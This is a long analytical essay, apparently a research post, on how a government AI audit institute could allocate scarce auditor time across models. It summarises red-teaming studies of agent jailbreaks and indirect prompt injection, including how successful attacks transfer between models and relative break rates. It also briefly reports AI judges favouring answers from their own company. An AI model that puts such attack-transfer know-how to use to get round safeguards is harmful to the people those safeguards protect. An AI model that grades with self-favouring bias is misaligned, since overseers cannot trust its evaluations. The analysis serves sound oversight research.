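| Weeks on A, B, C | Covered if C's stakes are 10 | Covered if C's stakes are 100 |
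|---|---|---|
| 8.4, 3.6, 0 | 105.6 | 105.6 |
| 7.9, 3.1, 1 | 104.5 | 124.4 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 100.6 | 136.0 |

Leaving C out is the best of the three divisions if the institute is right about C, and by far the worst if it is wrong. Giving C one week loses about 1 unit if the institute is right and gains about 19 if it is wrong, so it is worthwhile if there is more than about a one in twenty chance that C's stakes are really 100. Few regulators could justify a lower estimate than that for a model no one has examined.

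### Biased and compressed scores

When a score consistently underrates one kind of model, the errors don't average out. Suppose that stakes of 100 usually go with a compute score of 100, but A's developer has found a way to train the same model with a quarter of the compute. A then scores 25 and ranks below B. The institute loses 14 units, and it will repeat the mistake with every model from that developer until it corrects the score. A bias that affects every model equally is harmless, since doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

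The institute can easily correct the bias once it knows about it. If it learns that a developer is four times as efficient as its rivals, it can multiply that developer's compute by four before ranking its models. After Kaplan's announcement, a regulator that still ranked Claude models by unadjusted compute would be ignoring evidence it has. The defence based on expected stakes holds only if the regulator uses that evidence.

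Other scores give similar values to models with very different potential harms. A yes-or-no threshold gives every model above it the same score, and a benchmark can't separate models that all get full marks. Suppose A, with stakes of 100, and another model, with stakes of 1,000, are both above the threshold, and the institute tosses a coin to decide which gets six weeks and which gets four. At ten points a week, giving A the six weeks loses 180 units compared with giving it four, so the coin toss loses 90 on average.

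Averaging risk ratings can also hide an outlier. Suppose a regulator rates models from 1 to 5 for biological, cyber and fraud risks, and each extra point means ten times as much expected harm. One model gets 5, 1 and 1, for an average of 2.3. Another gets 3 in every category and ranks higher, although the first model's total expected harm is about 33 times as large. The regulator should convert the ratings into estimates of harm before adding them up. Or it could rank models by their worst category, which is cruder but would put these two in the right order.

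### A simulation of four ways to choose

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a regulator that receives more reports of AI risks and incidents than it can handle. The regulator ranks reports, whereas an audit institute ranks models, but both have limited staff and uncertain scores.

In the simulation, ordinary users send an average of 25 reports a month, organised crowdsourcing efforts 12, and experts 5. Each report gets random values for the staff time and other resources needed to handle it, its "accessibility" from 0 to 1 (how easily someone could run into the problem or exploit it), and its potential damage. The researchers assumed that expert reports usually take the most resources to handle, describe the least accessible problems and involve the most damage. Damage has a long tail,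 so a few reports are far more serious than the rest.

Each run lasts 15 months. The regulator spends the first three observing how much work comes in, and its monthly capacity is half of the average load. Cebrian and colleagues compared four policies:

- taking reports in the order they arrive
- choosing them at random
- choosing the affordable set with the highest total priority score
- using the same score but also rewarding a mix of risk types

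They ran each policy 100 times. The last column of the table divides mean damage by mean cost, which is a fairer comparison because cost, rather than the number of reports, limits the regulator's capacity.

| Policy | Mean potential damage per report handled | Mean cost per report | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Priority with diversity | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |
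| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| First come, first served | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |

Ranking reports by priority is clearly better than ignoring priority. The reports handled under the priority policy had about three times the potential damage of those handled first come, first served, and 2.4 times as much per unit of cost. The gap between random choice and first come, first served is probably mostly chance, because neither policy selects reports by damage and a few extreme reports can shift the average.

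Reports under the diversity policy had 18 per cent less potential damage on average than those under the pure priority policy, but they also cost less to handle, so the difference per unit of cost is only about 5 per cent. That is a small loss if covering more types of risk protects the regulator against errors in its scores.

The priority score can mislead because it compresses large differences in risk. It is log(1 + ad), where a is accessibility and d is potential damage. Cebrian and colleagues chose a logarithm so that extreme cases wouldn't dominate. The logarithm doesn't change which report ranks highest, but it can change which reports are handled, because the policy picks the set with the highest total score. Two reports with ad = 100 score slightly more together than one with ad = 10,000. If handling the two takes the same resources as handling the one, the policy picks the two and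 leaves the other unaddressed, though its expected damage is fifty times their combined total.

#### How neglected risks return

Cebrian and colleagues then let reporting depend on the regulator's choices. A group's incentive to report rises when the regulator handles more of the group's reports than the group expects, and falls when the regulator handles fewer. Each type of risk becomes rarer when the regulator deals with reports about it, and gradually becomes more common again when the regulator doesn't.

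Experts reported more over time, while ordinary users and crowdsourcing groups reported less. Security and AI alignment problems became rarer, but problems with user experience and content moderation came back. The regulator's attention therefore changed both the risks and the information the regulator had about them. A similar loop could affect audits if users stop reporting problems with low-ranked models because nobody acts on their reports. The institute would then have fewer complaints about those models and might conclude that they were safe.

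These results follow from the equations, so they illustrate how such a loop could work but aren't evidence that one exists. The researchers chose the parameters to resemble earlier findings about reporting, rather than measuring them at a regulator. The simulated priority policy favours expert reports partly because the researchers assumed that experts find the most damaging problems.

They also applied the method to 152,296 ChatGPT conversations flagged as toxic in the WildChat dataset. The priority policy again dealt with the highest-scoring cases first, as it was designed to. But they calculated potential damage as 500 times the highest score from a program that detects insults, threats and obscenity, so a politely worded request for help with a biological weapon could get a damage value close to zero, and no conversation could get one above 500. The exercise shows that the policy works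 on real conversations, but it can't show that the ranking matches real harm.

### The case for random audits

An institute that audits only high-ranked models can learn that some of them are safer than it thought, but it will learn that a low-ranked model is more dangerous than it thought only through an accident or a report from someone else. As it gathers more results, it may become more confident in the ranking without having checked the low-ranked models.

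The usual remedy is to choose some audits at random. The US Internal Revenue Service audits a random sample of tax returns as well as those that look suspicious. It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to improve the formulas that select returns for ordinary audits. Many people in the sample have paid what they owe, but their returns are still useful because they show what honest returns look like.

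Random selection has to include the models that the ranking would leave out. In the American workplace programme, it let researchers measure the effects of inspections, but only among workplaces that had reported high injury rates, so it couldn't reveal dangerous workplaces that had reported low rates.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, calculate how many random audits an AI company would need for a different purpose. They want auditors to question researchers about work that AI has largely done for them, to check that someone still understands it. If a share f of all pieces of work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

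1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. The same formula works for checking a ranking of models, where a "failure" is a low-ranked model that belongs near the top. If the ranking is wrong about a quarter of the low-ranked models, 17 random audits of them will almost certainly find at least one that is misranked.

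But 17 audits would take an AI institute about a year at the pace Britain's institute kept in its first two years. The formula also assumes that failures are independent and that an audit never misses one. If a one-week audit catches only 22 per cent of failures, the institute would need 81 audits for the same certainty. Longer audits would catch more failures but cost more.

Random audits are also poor at finding a single outlier. If one of 40 low-ranked models is extremely dangerous, four random audits have a one in ten chance of including it. Bodkin and colleagues recognise that random selection is less useful when failures are rare, and suggest relying more on warning signs then. They would make only a portion of audits random, possibly with separate samples from each part of the company. Auditors would have to carry out every randomly chosen audit but could skip others that seemed unnecessary.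 An AI institute would need a similar rule, because a sample isn't random if staff can replace a dull model with a more interesting one.

Assigning a small share of audits at random reduces coverage only slightly. In the three-model example, drawing lots covers 18 fewer units than sorted pairing, so an institute that drew lots for one batch of models in ten would lose an average of 1.8 units per batch. But it would get an unbiased but rough picture of the models it usually neglects. If it audited 4 randomly chosen models from 40 low-ranked ones and found 12 units of harm, it could estimate that similar audits of all 40 would find about 120.

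The institute would do better to look for outliers by running a cheap check on every model, such as a set of automated attacks and a few questions about each major type of misuse. FAR.AI has estimated that breaking some leading models costs less than $300, which suggests that basic checks of safeguards needn't cost much. The institute could use the results to correct its ranking before assigning the long audits. It could then save its random audits for models that passed the cheap check, to find what it missed.

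## What if several models share the same flaw?

The fourth condition, that harms add up without overlap, fails when models share flaws. Suppose A has all of B's flaws, and both developers fix whatever auditors find in A. If a six-week audit of A finds the flaws behind 60 per cent of the harm, fixing them leaves 12 of B's 30 units of harm, so auditing B would do little more good than auditing C.

### Why models share flaws

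The most obvious reason models share a flaw is that developers copy them. A developer can take a base model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, or train it a little further for a particular job. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish them. One IBM model has 146 derivatives, and models in the same family clearly resemble each other.

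*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) looks at 16,977 models with vulnerability warnings on the same site. Developers had used 136 of them as the base for 419 fine-tuned models. Three of those base models account for a quarter of the fine-tuned models, so auditing one popular base model could protect dozens of others. But inheritance probably doesn't explain most of the flaws. Of the 3,765 vulnerable models with a listed parent, only 57 have a parent that also carries a warning.

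Distillation can also lead models to share a flaw, since a model trained on another's outputs may learn its mistakes. Outsiders can't always tell when models are related. On one leaderboard, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, know of no publicly stated link between the two.

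Models with no common ancestor can still share flaws, because their developers train them with similar methods on much of the same internet text. Developers may also buy the same safeguard. If several companies use one supplier's filter to block dangerous requests, a trick that gets past the filter will work on all their models.

### Two audits for four models

Suppose an institute has time to audit two of four models, and each audit finds every flaw in the model. The models have four flaws among them. Flaws a and b would cause 30 units of harm each, and c and d would cause 25 each. An attacker needs only one model with a given flaw, so the flaw does the same harm whether one model has it or three. Once auditors find a flaw in any model, every developer fixes it.

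| Model | Flaws | Stakes, taken alone |
|---|---|---|
| P | a, b | 60 |
| Q (a copy of P) | a, b | 60 |
| R | a, c | 55 |
| S | b, d | 55 |

If the institute sorts by stakes, it audits P and Q. The first audit covers 60 units and the second adds none. That is the lowest total of the six possible pairs, and choosing a pair at random would cover 85 units on average.

One-by-one selection, which recalculates after every choice, does better. It also starts with P, but then Q would add nothing, while either R or S would add 25 and bring the total to 85. The best pair is R and S, which between them have all four flaws and cover 110 units. One-by-one selection misses this pair because P is the best single choice, so it picks P first.

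A function like this one is "submodular", which means that an audit never adds more to a larger set of audits than to a smaller set within it. If f(X) is the harm covered by auditing the set of models X, then for any larger set Y that contains X, and any model m outside Y,

f(X ∪ {m}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {m}) − f(Y)

An audit of R, for example, adds 55 units if it comes first and 25 if it comes after P.

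#### A guarantee for one-by-one selection

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that when the function is submodular and an extra audit never reduces coverage, one-by-one selection of k audits always reaches at least

1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

of the best possible coverage. That is 75 per cent for two audits and 67 per cent for five. As k grows, the figure falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, but never below it. The example is close to the worst case for two audits, since 85 is 77 per cent of 110.

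The proof uses the gap between what the institute has covered so far and what the best k audits would cover. Adding all k of those audits to the ones already chosen would close the gap. Because audits overlap, the gains from adding each one separately must sum to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The institute always picks the audit with the largest gain, so every pick closes at least that share. In the example, the first pick must cover at least half of 110, and P covers 60. That leaves a gap of 50, so the second pick must add at least 25, and R adds exactly that.

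Sorting by stakes has no such guarantee. With k audits, it may achieve little more than 1/k of the best possible coverage. Suppose an institute can do ten audits. Its ten highest-stakes models are all copies of one model with stakes of 60, and there are also nine unrelated models with stakes of 59. Sorting by stakes selects the ten copies and covers 60 units. Auditing one copy and the nine unrelated models would cover 591.

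An institute may not need a shortcut, because a computer can quickly check all 142,506 ways to choose five models from 30. But both this check and the guarantee for one-by-one selection require the institute to know which models share which flaws before it has audited them. Without that knowledge, the institute could at least spread its audits over different families of models, much as the diversity policy that Cebrian and colleagues simulated spreads effort over types of risk.

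#### When a second look is worth having

So far, we have assumed that one audit finds every flaw in a model. If auditors miss some flaws, testing the copy gives them another chance to find the ones they missed in the original. For the next table, we assume that each audit has the same independent chance of finding each flaw in the model.

| Models audited | Every flaw found | Half found | A fifth found |
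|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q (sorted by stakes) | 60 | 45 | 21.6 |
| P and R (one by one) | 85 | 50 | 21.8 |
| R and S (best pair) | 110 | 55 | 22.0 |

Overlap matters a great deal if an institute's audits are thorough. It hardly matters if they find little, as in the last column, where a second look at flaws a and b is worth nearly as much as a first look at c and d. This assumes that the two audits are independent, which is generous, because the same team using the same methods on Q would probably miss what it missed on P.

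Auditing a copy may also take less time, because the auditors have already built the tests. If auditing Q takes two days and auditing R takes six weeks, the institute should compare how much harm each audit would cover per week of work, and a brief audit of Q may then be worthwhile.

### How often a weakness carries over

The most direct evidence comes from two public competitions to trick AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the first, the exercise with the security company Gray Swan in which Britain's AI Security Institute counted 62,000 vulnerabilities. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. The researchers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. Nearly all the models broke the rules in most of the 44 scenarios within 10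 to 100 tries, and the attacks also worked on two models that weren't in the competition. Models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses.

The follow-up shows that attacks carry over much better from robust models to weaker ones than the reverse. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, took 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one of 13 models and tried them on all the others. Only 44 of these had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to trick, but those 44 had success rates of 44 to 81 per cent across the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open-weight model, never worked on Opus. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from a single participant, covered nine models and 21 of the 41 scenarios.

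A flaw in a well-defended model is likely to be in many others, while auditing a weak model teaches us little about strong ones. This may still not justify starting with the strongest model, because flaws there take more attempts to find. A successful attack on Opus worked on between five and ten of the other twelve models on average, but each one took about 17 times as many attempts as on Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.5 per cent of attempts succeeded, compared with 8.5 per cent).

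These figures probably overstate how much models have in common. Dziemian and colleagues point out that participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on the next, so some of the overlap comes from the attackers. Their tests also used only attacks that had already succeeded at least once.

#### Shared mistakes

Answers to exam questions are weaker evidence about safeguards, but they are available for far more models. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced 13 and 33 per cent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models, even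 from different companies. An institute that concentrates on frontier models may therefore face more shared flaws.

However, random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically with the baseline and the set of models. The same problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Two good forecasters working independently would also make correlated errors, because both would be wrong when something surprising happened.

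Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found more agreement than chance would produce among 38 models on ten benchmarks, even after allowing for how attractive each wrong answer was to the other models in their sample. To predict this excess agreement, they compressed pairs of models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions, because two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. The pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much excess agreement as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, on a scale where 1 is the maximum). An institute could use a measure like this to choose models that are less likely to share flaws, although nobody has shown that it predicts shared weaknesses in safeguards.

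Shared mistakes also matter when the auditor is an AI model. Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers. Each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Shared mistakes also reduce the benefit of adding more models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among five programs, written by different models, improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. So an institute that uses AI to audit P should probably choose a model as unlike P as possible.

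### Whether the fix reaches every model

The case for auditing R and S depends on developers learning about flaws found in each other's models. The next table compares the results when every developer fixes a flaw after one discovery and when only the audited model's developer does. The last two columns also drop the assumption that attackers need just one model. In those columns, a flaw harms each model's users separately, as bad medical advice would, so flaw a causes 30 units of harm in each of P, Q and R.

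| Models audited | One model is enough for attackers: all fix | One model is enough: only audited models fixed | Separate harm in each model: all fix | Separate harm: only audited models fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 60 | 0 | 180 | 120 |
| P and R | 85 | 25 | 205 | 115 |
| R and S | 110 | 50 | 230 | 110 |

If the harms are separate and nobody shares findings, it is again best to audit the models with the highest stakes, because each audit protects only its own model's users. If attackers need only one model with a given flaw and nobody shares findings, auditing P and Q achieves nothing, since attackers can still use flaw a in R and flaw b in S. Sharing the findings is worth at least 60 units, whichever pair the institute audits.

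Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recommend centres to send reports of flaws to everyone affected, as already happens with software vulnerabilities. Companies and agencies would subscribe to labels on the reports, so Meta, for instance, would get every report about Llama 3.3. This would work well for copies of a known model. It would be less useful for a flaw in Claude that also affects Gemini, unless somebody tests Gemini for it and adds that label to the report.

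The organisers of the 2026 competition gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the British and American government institutes the complete set. A company didn't automatically see attacks on a rival's closed model, even though many of the attacks on Opus would have worked on its own model. It could ask the organisers to test its model on the larger benchmark. Companies have a reason to keep such attacks from competitors, but a government institute with the full set is well placed to warn everyone whose model is vulnerable.

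Developers who are warned about a shared flaw still have to fix it. If the flaw is in a filter that two developers share, both can install the new version, but if it comes from training, each may have to retrain its own model and check that the fix worked.

### The EU's exemption for "similarly safe" models

The EU already lets developers skip some work on models that resemble one they have assessed. The rule is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the code's safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The full text is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

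A developer that follows the code normally has to get independent outsiders to evaluate a model, unless it can't find qualified ones or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In the second case, it also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. The comparison applies to one type of risk at a time, so a model could be exempt for cyberattacks and still need an outside evaluation for biological weapons.

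To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. Its scores on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. And no known difference between the two models, including in safeguards, could foreseeably make the risk materially greater. The developer must leave a wide margin for uncertainty on the last two conditions.

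In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, explains the purpose with three Claude models of different sizes. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar safeguards, it has little more to do for those two. The same reasoning would lead an institute to skip Q after auditing P, and it frees scarce outside evaluators for models that are really new.

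But the exemption can apply even when no outsider has audited P. A model that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the code, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. If an evaluation of P missed a flaw, Q probably has it too. When a model loses its reference status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

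#### Copies that have lost their safeguards

The greater danger is that a copy has the original's abilities without its protections. Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards unintentionally, and anyone with an open-weight model can remove them on purpose. The code partly allows for this by comparing single versions of models, so a version without safeguards can't qualify just because it has the same name as a safe one. But the quick benchmarks measure only capabilities. For safeguards, the code requires only that there are no known differences that matter, and a developer who hasn't tested the copy may not know of any.

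Related models can differ in how often attacks on them succeed. In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 per cent on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 per cent on Haiku 4.5. All three rates are low, and a successful attack on a smaller model may do less damage. But attacks succeeded more than twice as often on Haiku as on Opus, which would be its reference model in an arrangement like the one Campos describes.

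Suppose Q has lost a safeguard that P still has, and the extra flaw this causes adds 40 units, bringing the total to 150. An institute that treats Q as identical to P will audit R and S and cover 110 units. Auditing Q and either R or S would cover 125. If the institute has already chosen R and only suspects that Q has lost the safeguard, a full audit of Q is a better second choice than S only if the chance of the loss is above 62.5 per cent.

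Few copies would meet that standard, but the institute can check without a full audit. It can run the attacks it used on P against Q, which might take a day, and move Q up the list if any of them work better than they did on P.

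## What if models arrive one at a time and auditors are specialists?

The fifth condition was that any auditor can audit any model and that all the models arrive at once. But an expert in pathogens can't do the work of an expert in hacking. Developers also launch models throughout the year, so an institute has to commit staff to one model before it knows which models will come next.

### When the best team should not get the riskiest model

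Suppose an institute has two teams. The biology team detects 50 per cent of biological harm and 10 per cent of cyber harm, while the cyber team detects 5 per cent of biological harm and 30 per cent of cyber harm. Model A has stakes of 100, all from cyber harm, and model B has stakes of 30, all from biological harm.

The biology team has the best record, since its 50 per cent is the highest rate either team achieves at anything. If the institute therefore sends it to A, it covers 10 units there and the cyber team covers 1.5 on B, for a total of 11.5. If the cyber team goes to A and the biology team to B, they cover 30 and 15 units, for a total of 45, almost four times as much.

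The rearrangement inequality doesn't apply here, because each team's detection rate depends on the model it examines.

Even a team that is better at everything shouldn't always get the riskiest model. Suppose the biology team improved until it detected 40 per cent of cyber harm, which would put it ahead of the cyber team in both fields. Sending it to A would cover 41.5 units in total, less than the 45 covered by sending it to B, because the cyber team would find almost nothing on B. Economists call this comparative advantage. The biology team should go to A only if it detects more than 43.5 per cent of cyber harm.

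### The assignment problem

Matching each team to a different model to maximise the total is called the assignment problem. The standard solution is the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955.

We can see how it works by adding a team of generalists and model C to the example. Model C has stakes of 10 and runs industrial equipment of a kind the cyber team knows very well. The table shows how much harm each team would cover on each model.

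| Team | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Cyber | 30 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Generalists | 28 | 3 | 1 |

Sending the generalists to A, the biology team to B and the cyber team to C gives a total of 49 units. A manager might instead start with the largest number in the table and send the cyber team to A, leaving B to the biology team and C to the generalists. That total is only 46, because the generalists are almost as good as the cyber team on A but much worse on C.

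The algorithm finds this assignment by setting a deduction for each model, in units of harm. Each team subtracts the deduction from the harm it would prevent on that model, and chooses the model with the most left. When all three deductions are zero, the cyber team and the generalists both choose A. If the deduction for A rises to 24, the cyber team has 6 left on A, the same as on C, so it can move to C. The generalists have 4 left on A, which is more than they could get on B or C, so they stay. The biology team still prefers B.

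These prices also prove that no assignment covers more than 49 units. After paying, the teams have 4, 15 and 6 units left, or 25 altogether, and no team could have more left with a different model. Every assignment uses each model once, so the teams always pay 24 units in total and can cover at most 25 + 24 = 49.

With 30 teams and 30 models, a computer needs tens of thousands of such steps, which take a fraction of a second. Filling in the table is much harder, because the institute would need 900 estimates of what a team would find, one for each pairing of team and model. Sorted pairing needs only two ranked lists.

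A simpler method is to keep a separate ranking for each field. Cyber testers would take models in order of their cyber stakes, and biologists in order of their biological stakes. A model dangerous in both ways would get both teams. Testers within one field are more alike, so sorted pairing is easier to defend there. But the institute would need a separate risk weight for each field.

### How specialised auditors are

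Different kinds of audit also need different people. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) point out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that audits of a model need scarce AI safety specialists, while people with ordinary IT and security skills can do much of the auditing of the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring. Governance audits follow established methods and need few special tools. An institute could probably hire governance auditors quite easily, but it couldn't move them to red-teaming when a dangerous model arrived.

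In a forum post about outside risk assessment, Redwood researcher Buck separates people who generate facts, such as testers who try to break a model's safeguards, from people who analyse evidence, such as reviewers of a company's own risk report. Buck suspects that the two jobs take very different skills and doubts that one organisation should do both. This is only an impression, and Buck's own examples include a report in which the evaluator METR did both. But if it is even roughly right, an institute is less flexible than you would think from its total auditor-weeks.

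### Deciding before the next model arrives

*A Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem* (Derman, Lieberman and Ross, 1972) solves the problem of timing. In its model, n jobs arrive one at a time, and each has a random value that becomes known on arrival. A manager must immediately assign each job to one of n workers, each of whom can take only one job. The reward is the job's value multiplied by the worker's success rate. For an institute, the jobs are models, their values are stakes, and the workers are audits with different detection rates.

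Start with two models and two audits, with detection rates d and d′, where d is the larger. The first model has stakes s, and the institute expects the second to have stakes m on average. By the swapping formula from the proof of the rearrangement inequality, using the larger audit now instead of saving it changes expected coverage by

(s − m)(d − d′)

The institute should therefore use the larger audit now if s is greater than m, regardless of how much better the larger audit is.

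Suppose stakes are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The second model's expected stakes are 1/2, so 1/2 is the cut-off when two models remain.

For three models, the institute first works out what will happen to the last two. Half the time, the first of those two will have stakes above 1/2, averaging 3/4, and will get the larger audit. Otherwise, the larger audit will go to the last model, whose stakes average 1/2. The model that gets the larger audit therefore has expected stakes of 5/8. The other has expected stakes of 3/8, because the two expected values must add up to 1.

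When the first of the three models arrives, the institute ranks it against these two expected values. The model gets the largest audit if its stakes are above 5/8, the smallest if they are below 3/8, and the middle one otherwise. This is still sorted pairing, but with expected stakes for the models the institute hasn't seen.

Khatibi and Jacobson (2018), in *Generalized Sequential Stochastic Assignment Problem*, give the general recursion. Write a(i, n) for the i-th lowest cut-off when n models remain, and G(x) for the chance that a model's stakes are at most x. Then

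a(i, n+1) = ∫ x dG(x) + a(i−1, n) G(a(i−1, n)) + a(i, n) [1 − G(a(i, n))]

where the integral runs from a(i−1, n) to a(i, n). The formula gives the expected stakes of the model that will get the i-th smallest of n audits. The integral covers the case where the next model gets that audit. In the second term, the next model takes a smaller audit, and in the third it takes a larger one. For four models, the cut-offs come to about 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70.

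The next table shows how much an institute loses by not knowing the future.

| How the institute assigns audits | Two models, audits detecting 60% and 20% | Three models, audits detecting 60%, 40% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| With hindsight | 0.467 | 0.700 |
| With the best cut-offs | 0.450 | 0.678 |
| First come, first served, largest audit first | 0.400 | 0.600 |

Cut-offs recover three-quarters of the difference between first come, first served and perfect hindsight with two models, and slightly more with three.

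The cut-offs do even better in the three-model example, where the stakes are further apart. Suppose the institute has audits of 6, 4 and 2 weeks, which detect 60, 40 and 20 per cent. It expects each new model to have stakes of 100, 30 or 10 with equal probability, and the models that arrive are A, B and C. The cut-offs are about 29 and 64 for the first model and 47 for the second. In five of the six possible orders of arrival, the institute covers 74 units, the most it could have covered with hindsight. If A comes first and B second, it covers 70, because it gives B the two-week audit and saves the four-week one in case another model like A arrives. First come, first served averages 56 and can cover as little as 38.

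### What the cut-offs assume

A real institute doesn't know how many models will arrive. Nikolaev and Jacobson (2010), in *Stochastic Sequential Decision Making with a Random Number of Jobs*, solve this by treating models that never arrive as having zero stakes. For example, if a second model has only an even chance of arriving, its expected stakes fall from 1/2 to 1/4, and so does the cut-off. The less certain the institute is that more models will arrive, the more readily it should use its best audit now. *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (2019) also extends the theorem to an unknown number of jobs.

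The original theorem also assumes that the value of one job carries no information about the value of the next. This is doubtful for AI models, since competitors use similar methods and react to each other's launches. Nikolaev and Jacobson cite a 1986 proof by Kennedy that cut-offs are still the best policy without this assumption, but the institute may have to change the cut-offs as it learns from each arrival.

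Audit teams also become free at different times. In *Stochastic Sequential Assignment Problem with Arrivals*, Righter lets workers as well as jobs arrive over time and finds that cut-offs should still send better workers to more valuable jobs. But the choices that are best for each individual are then no longer best overall, which is a reason to assign audit teams centrally.

An institute with no idea what stakes to expect has to learn from the first few models. Khatibi and Jacobson start from the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and can't go back to anyone already rejected. To have the best chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should reject roughly the first 37 per cent and then hire the next one who beats them all. Auditors can't ignore the first third of the year's models, so Khatibi and Jacobson propose ways to assign workers during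 the learning phase too.

The British institute has tested dozens of models, so it has some experience to draw on, but old models may be a poor guide to new ones. Suppose an institute expects each of two models to have stakes between 0 and 1, but AI has advanced and the second model's true range is 0 to 2. The cut-off for using the larger audit on the first model should then rise from 1/2 to 1, which means the institute should always save that audit for the second. With audits detecting 60 and 20 per cent, this would cover 0.70 units on average, compared with 0.65 under the old cut-off. If stakes are rising quickly, an institute should be slower to commit its best people.

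Yet staff time can't be stored. If six testers have nothing to do in June, the institute can't use those weeks in November. It can keep a reserve only by giving people work they can interrupt, such as building tests or doing research. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem, where workers just wait.

### Short windows and crowded launches

When a model arrives, outside testers may have little time. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, Anthropic gave METR access for 10 business days. In that time, METR (2026) ran a few of its own tests of how well the model could do AI research. It based its assessment, which it called preliminary, mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

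This is one evaluator's window for one model, and others may get more or less time. The American executive order allows the government up to 30 days. In a window of 10 business days, an institute needs six people working at once to do 12 auditor-weeks of testing. A short window is especially bad for an all-or-nothing audit, which is worth little if the testers can't finish.

A fixed minimum would at least make testing time predictable. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that developers wait a set number of days before using a new model internally for anything but safety testing. The wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to appear, such as those involving long tasks or many copies of a model working together. It would begin when the developer gave an auditor a digital fingerprint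 of the model. The wait would also address a weakness of testing just before public release, which can come too late for risks that emerge during development. Britain's AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge at this earlier stage.

Launches also tend to cluster. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all came out on September 22, 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). When several models arrive together, an institute can compare them directly and has less need for cut-offs, but it has less time for each. Suppose an institute can do 12 auditor-weeks of work in one launch window, and its auditors find 22 per cent of a model's remaining harm per auditor-week. If A, B and C came in separate windows, each could get 12 auditor-weeks, and the institute would cover 133 of the 140 units. If all three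 came at once, the best division of the 12 auditor-weeks would cover only 105.6. Developers could therefore help considerably by spacing out their launches or by telling auditors in confidence what to expect.

Updates add to auditors' workload. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major releases occur about every 110 days. If a developer replaced A at that pace and each version needed a six-week audit, A alone would take about 20 auditor-weeks a year. Intervals can now be much shorter. For example, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. Even a model that never changes may need another audit, because people keep inventing jailbreaks and prompting methods.

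### When testers lose access

An institute can't use its specialists, even if the right ones are available, if it doesn't have access to the model. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

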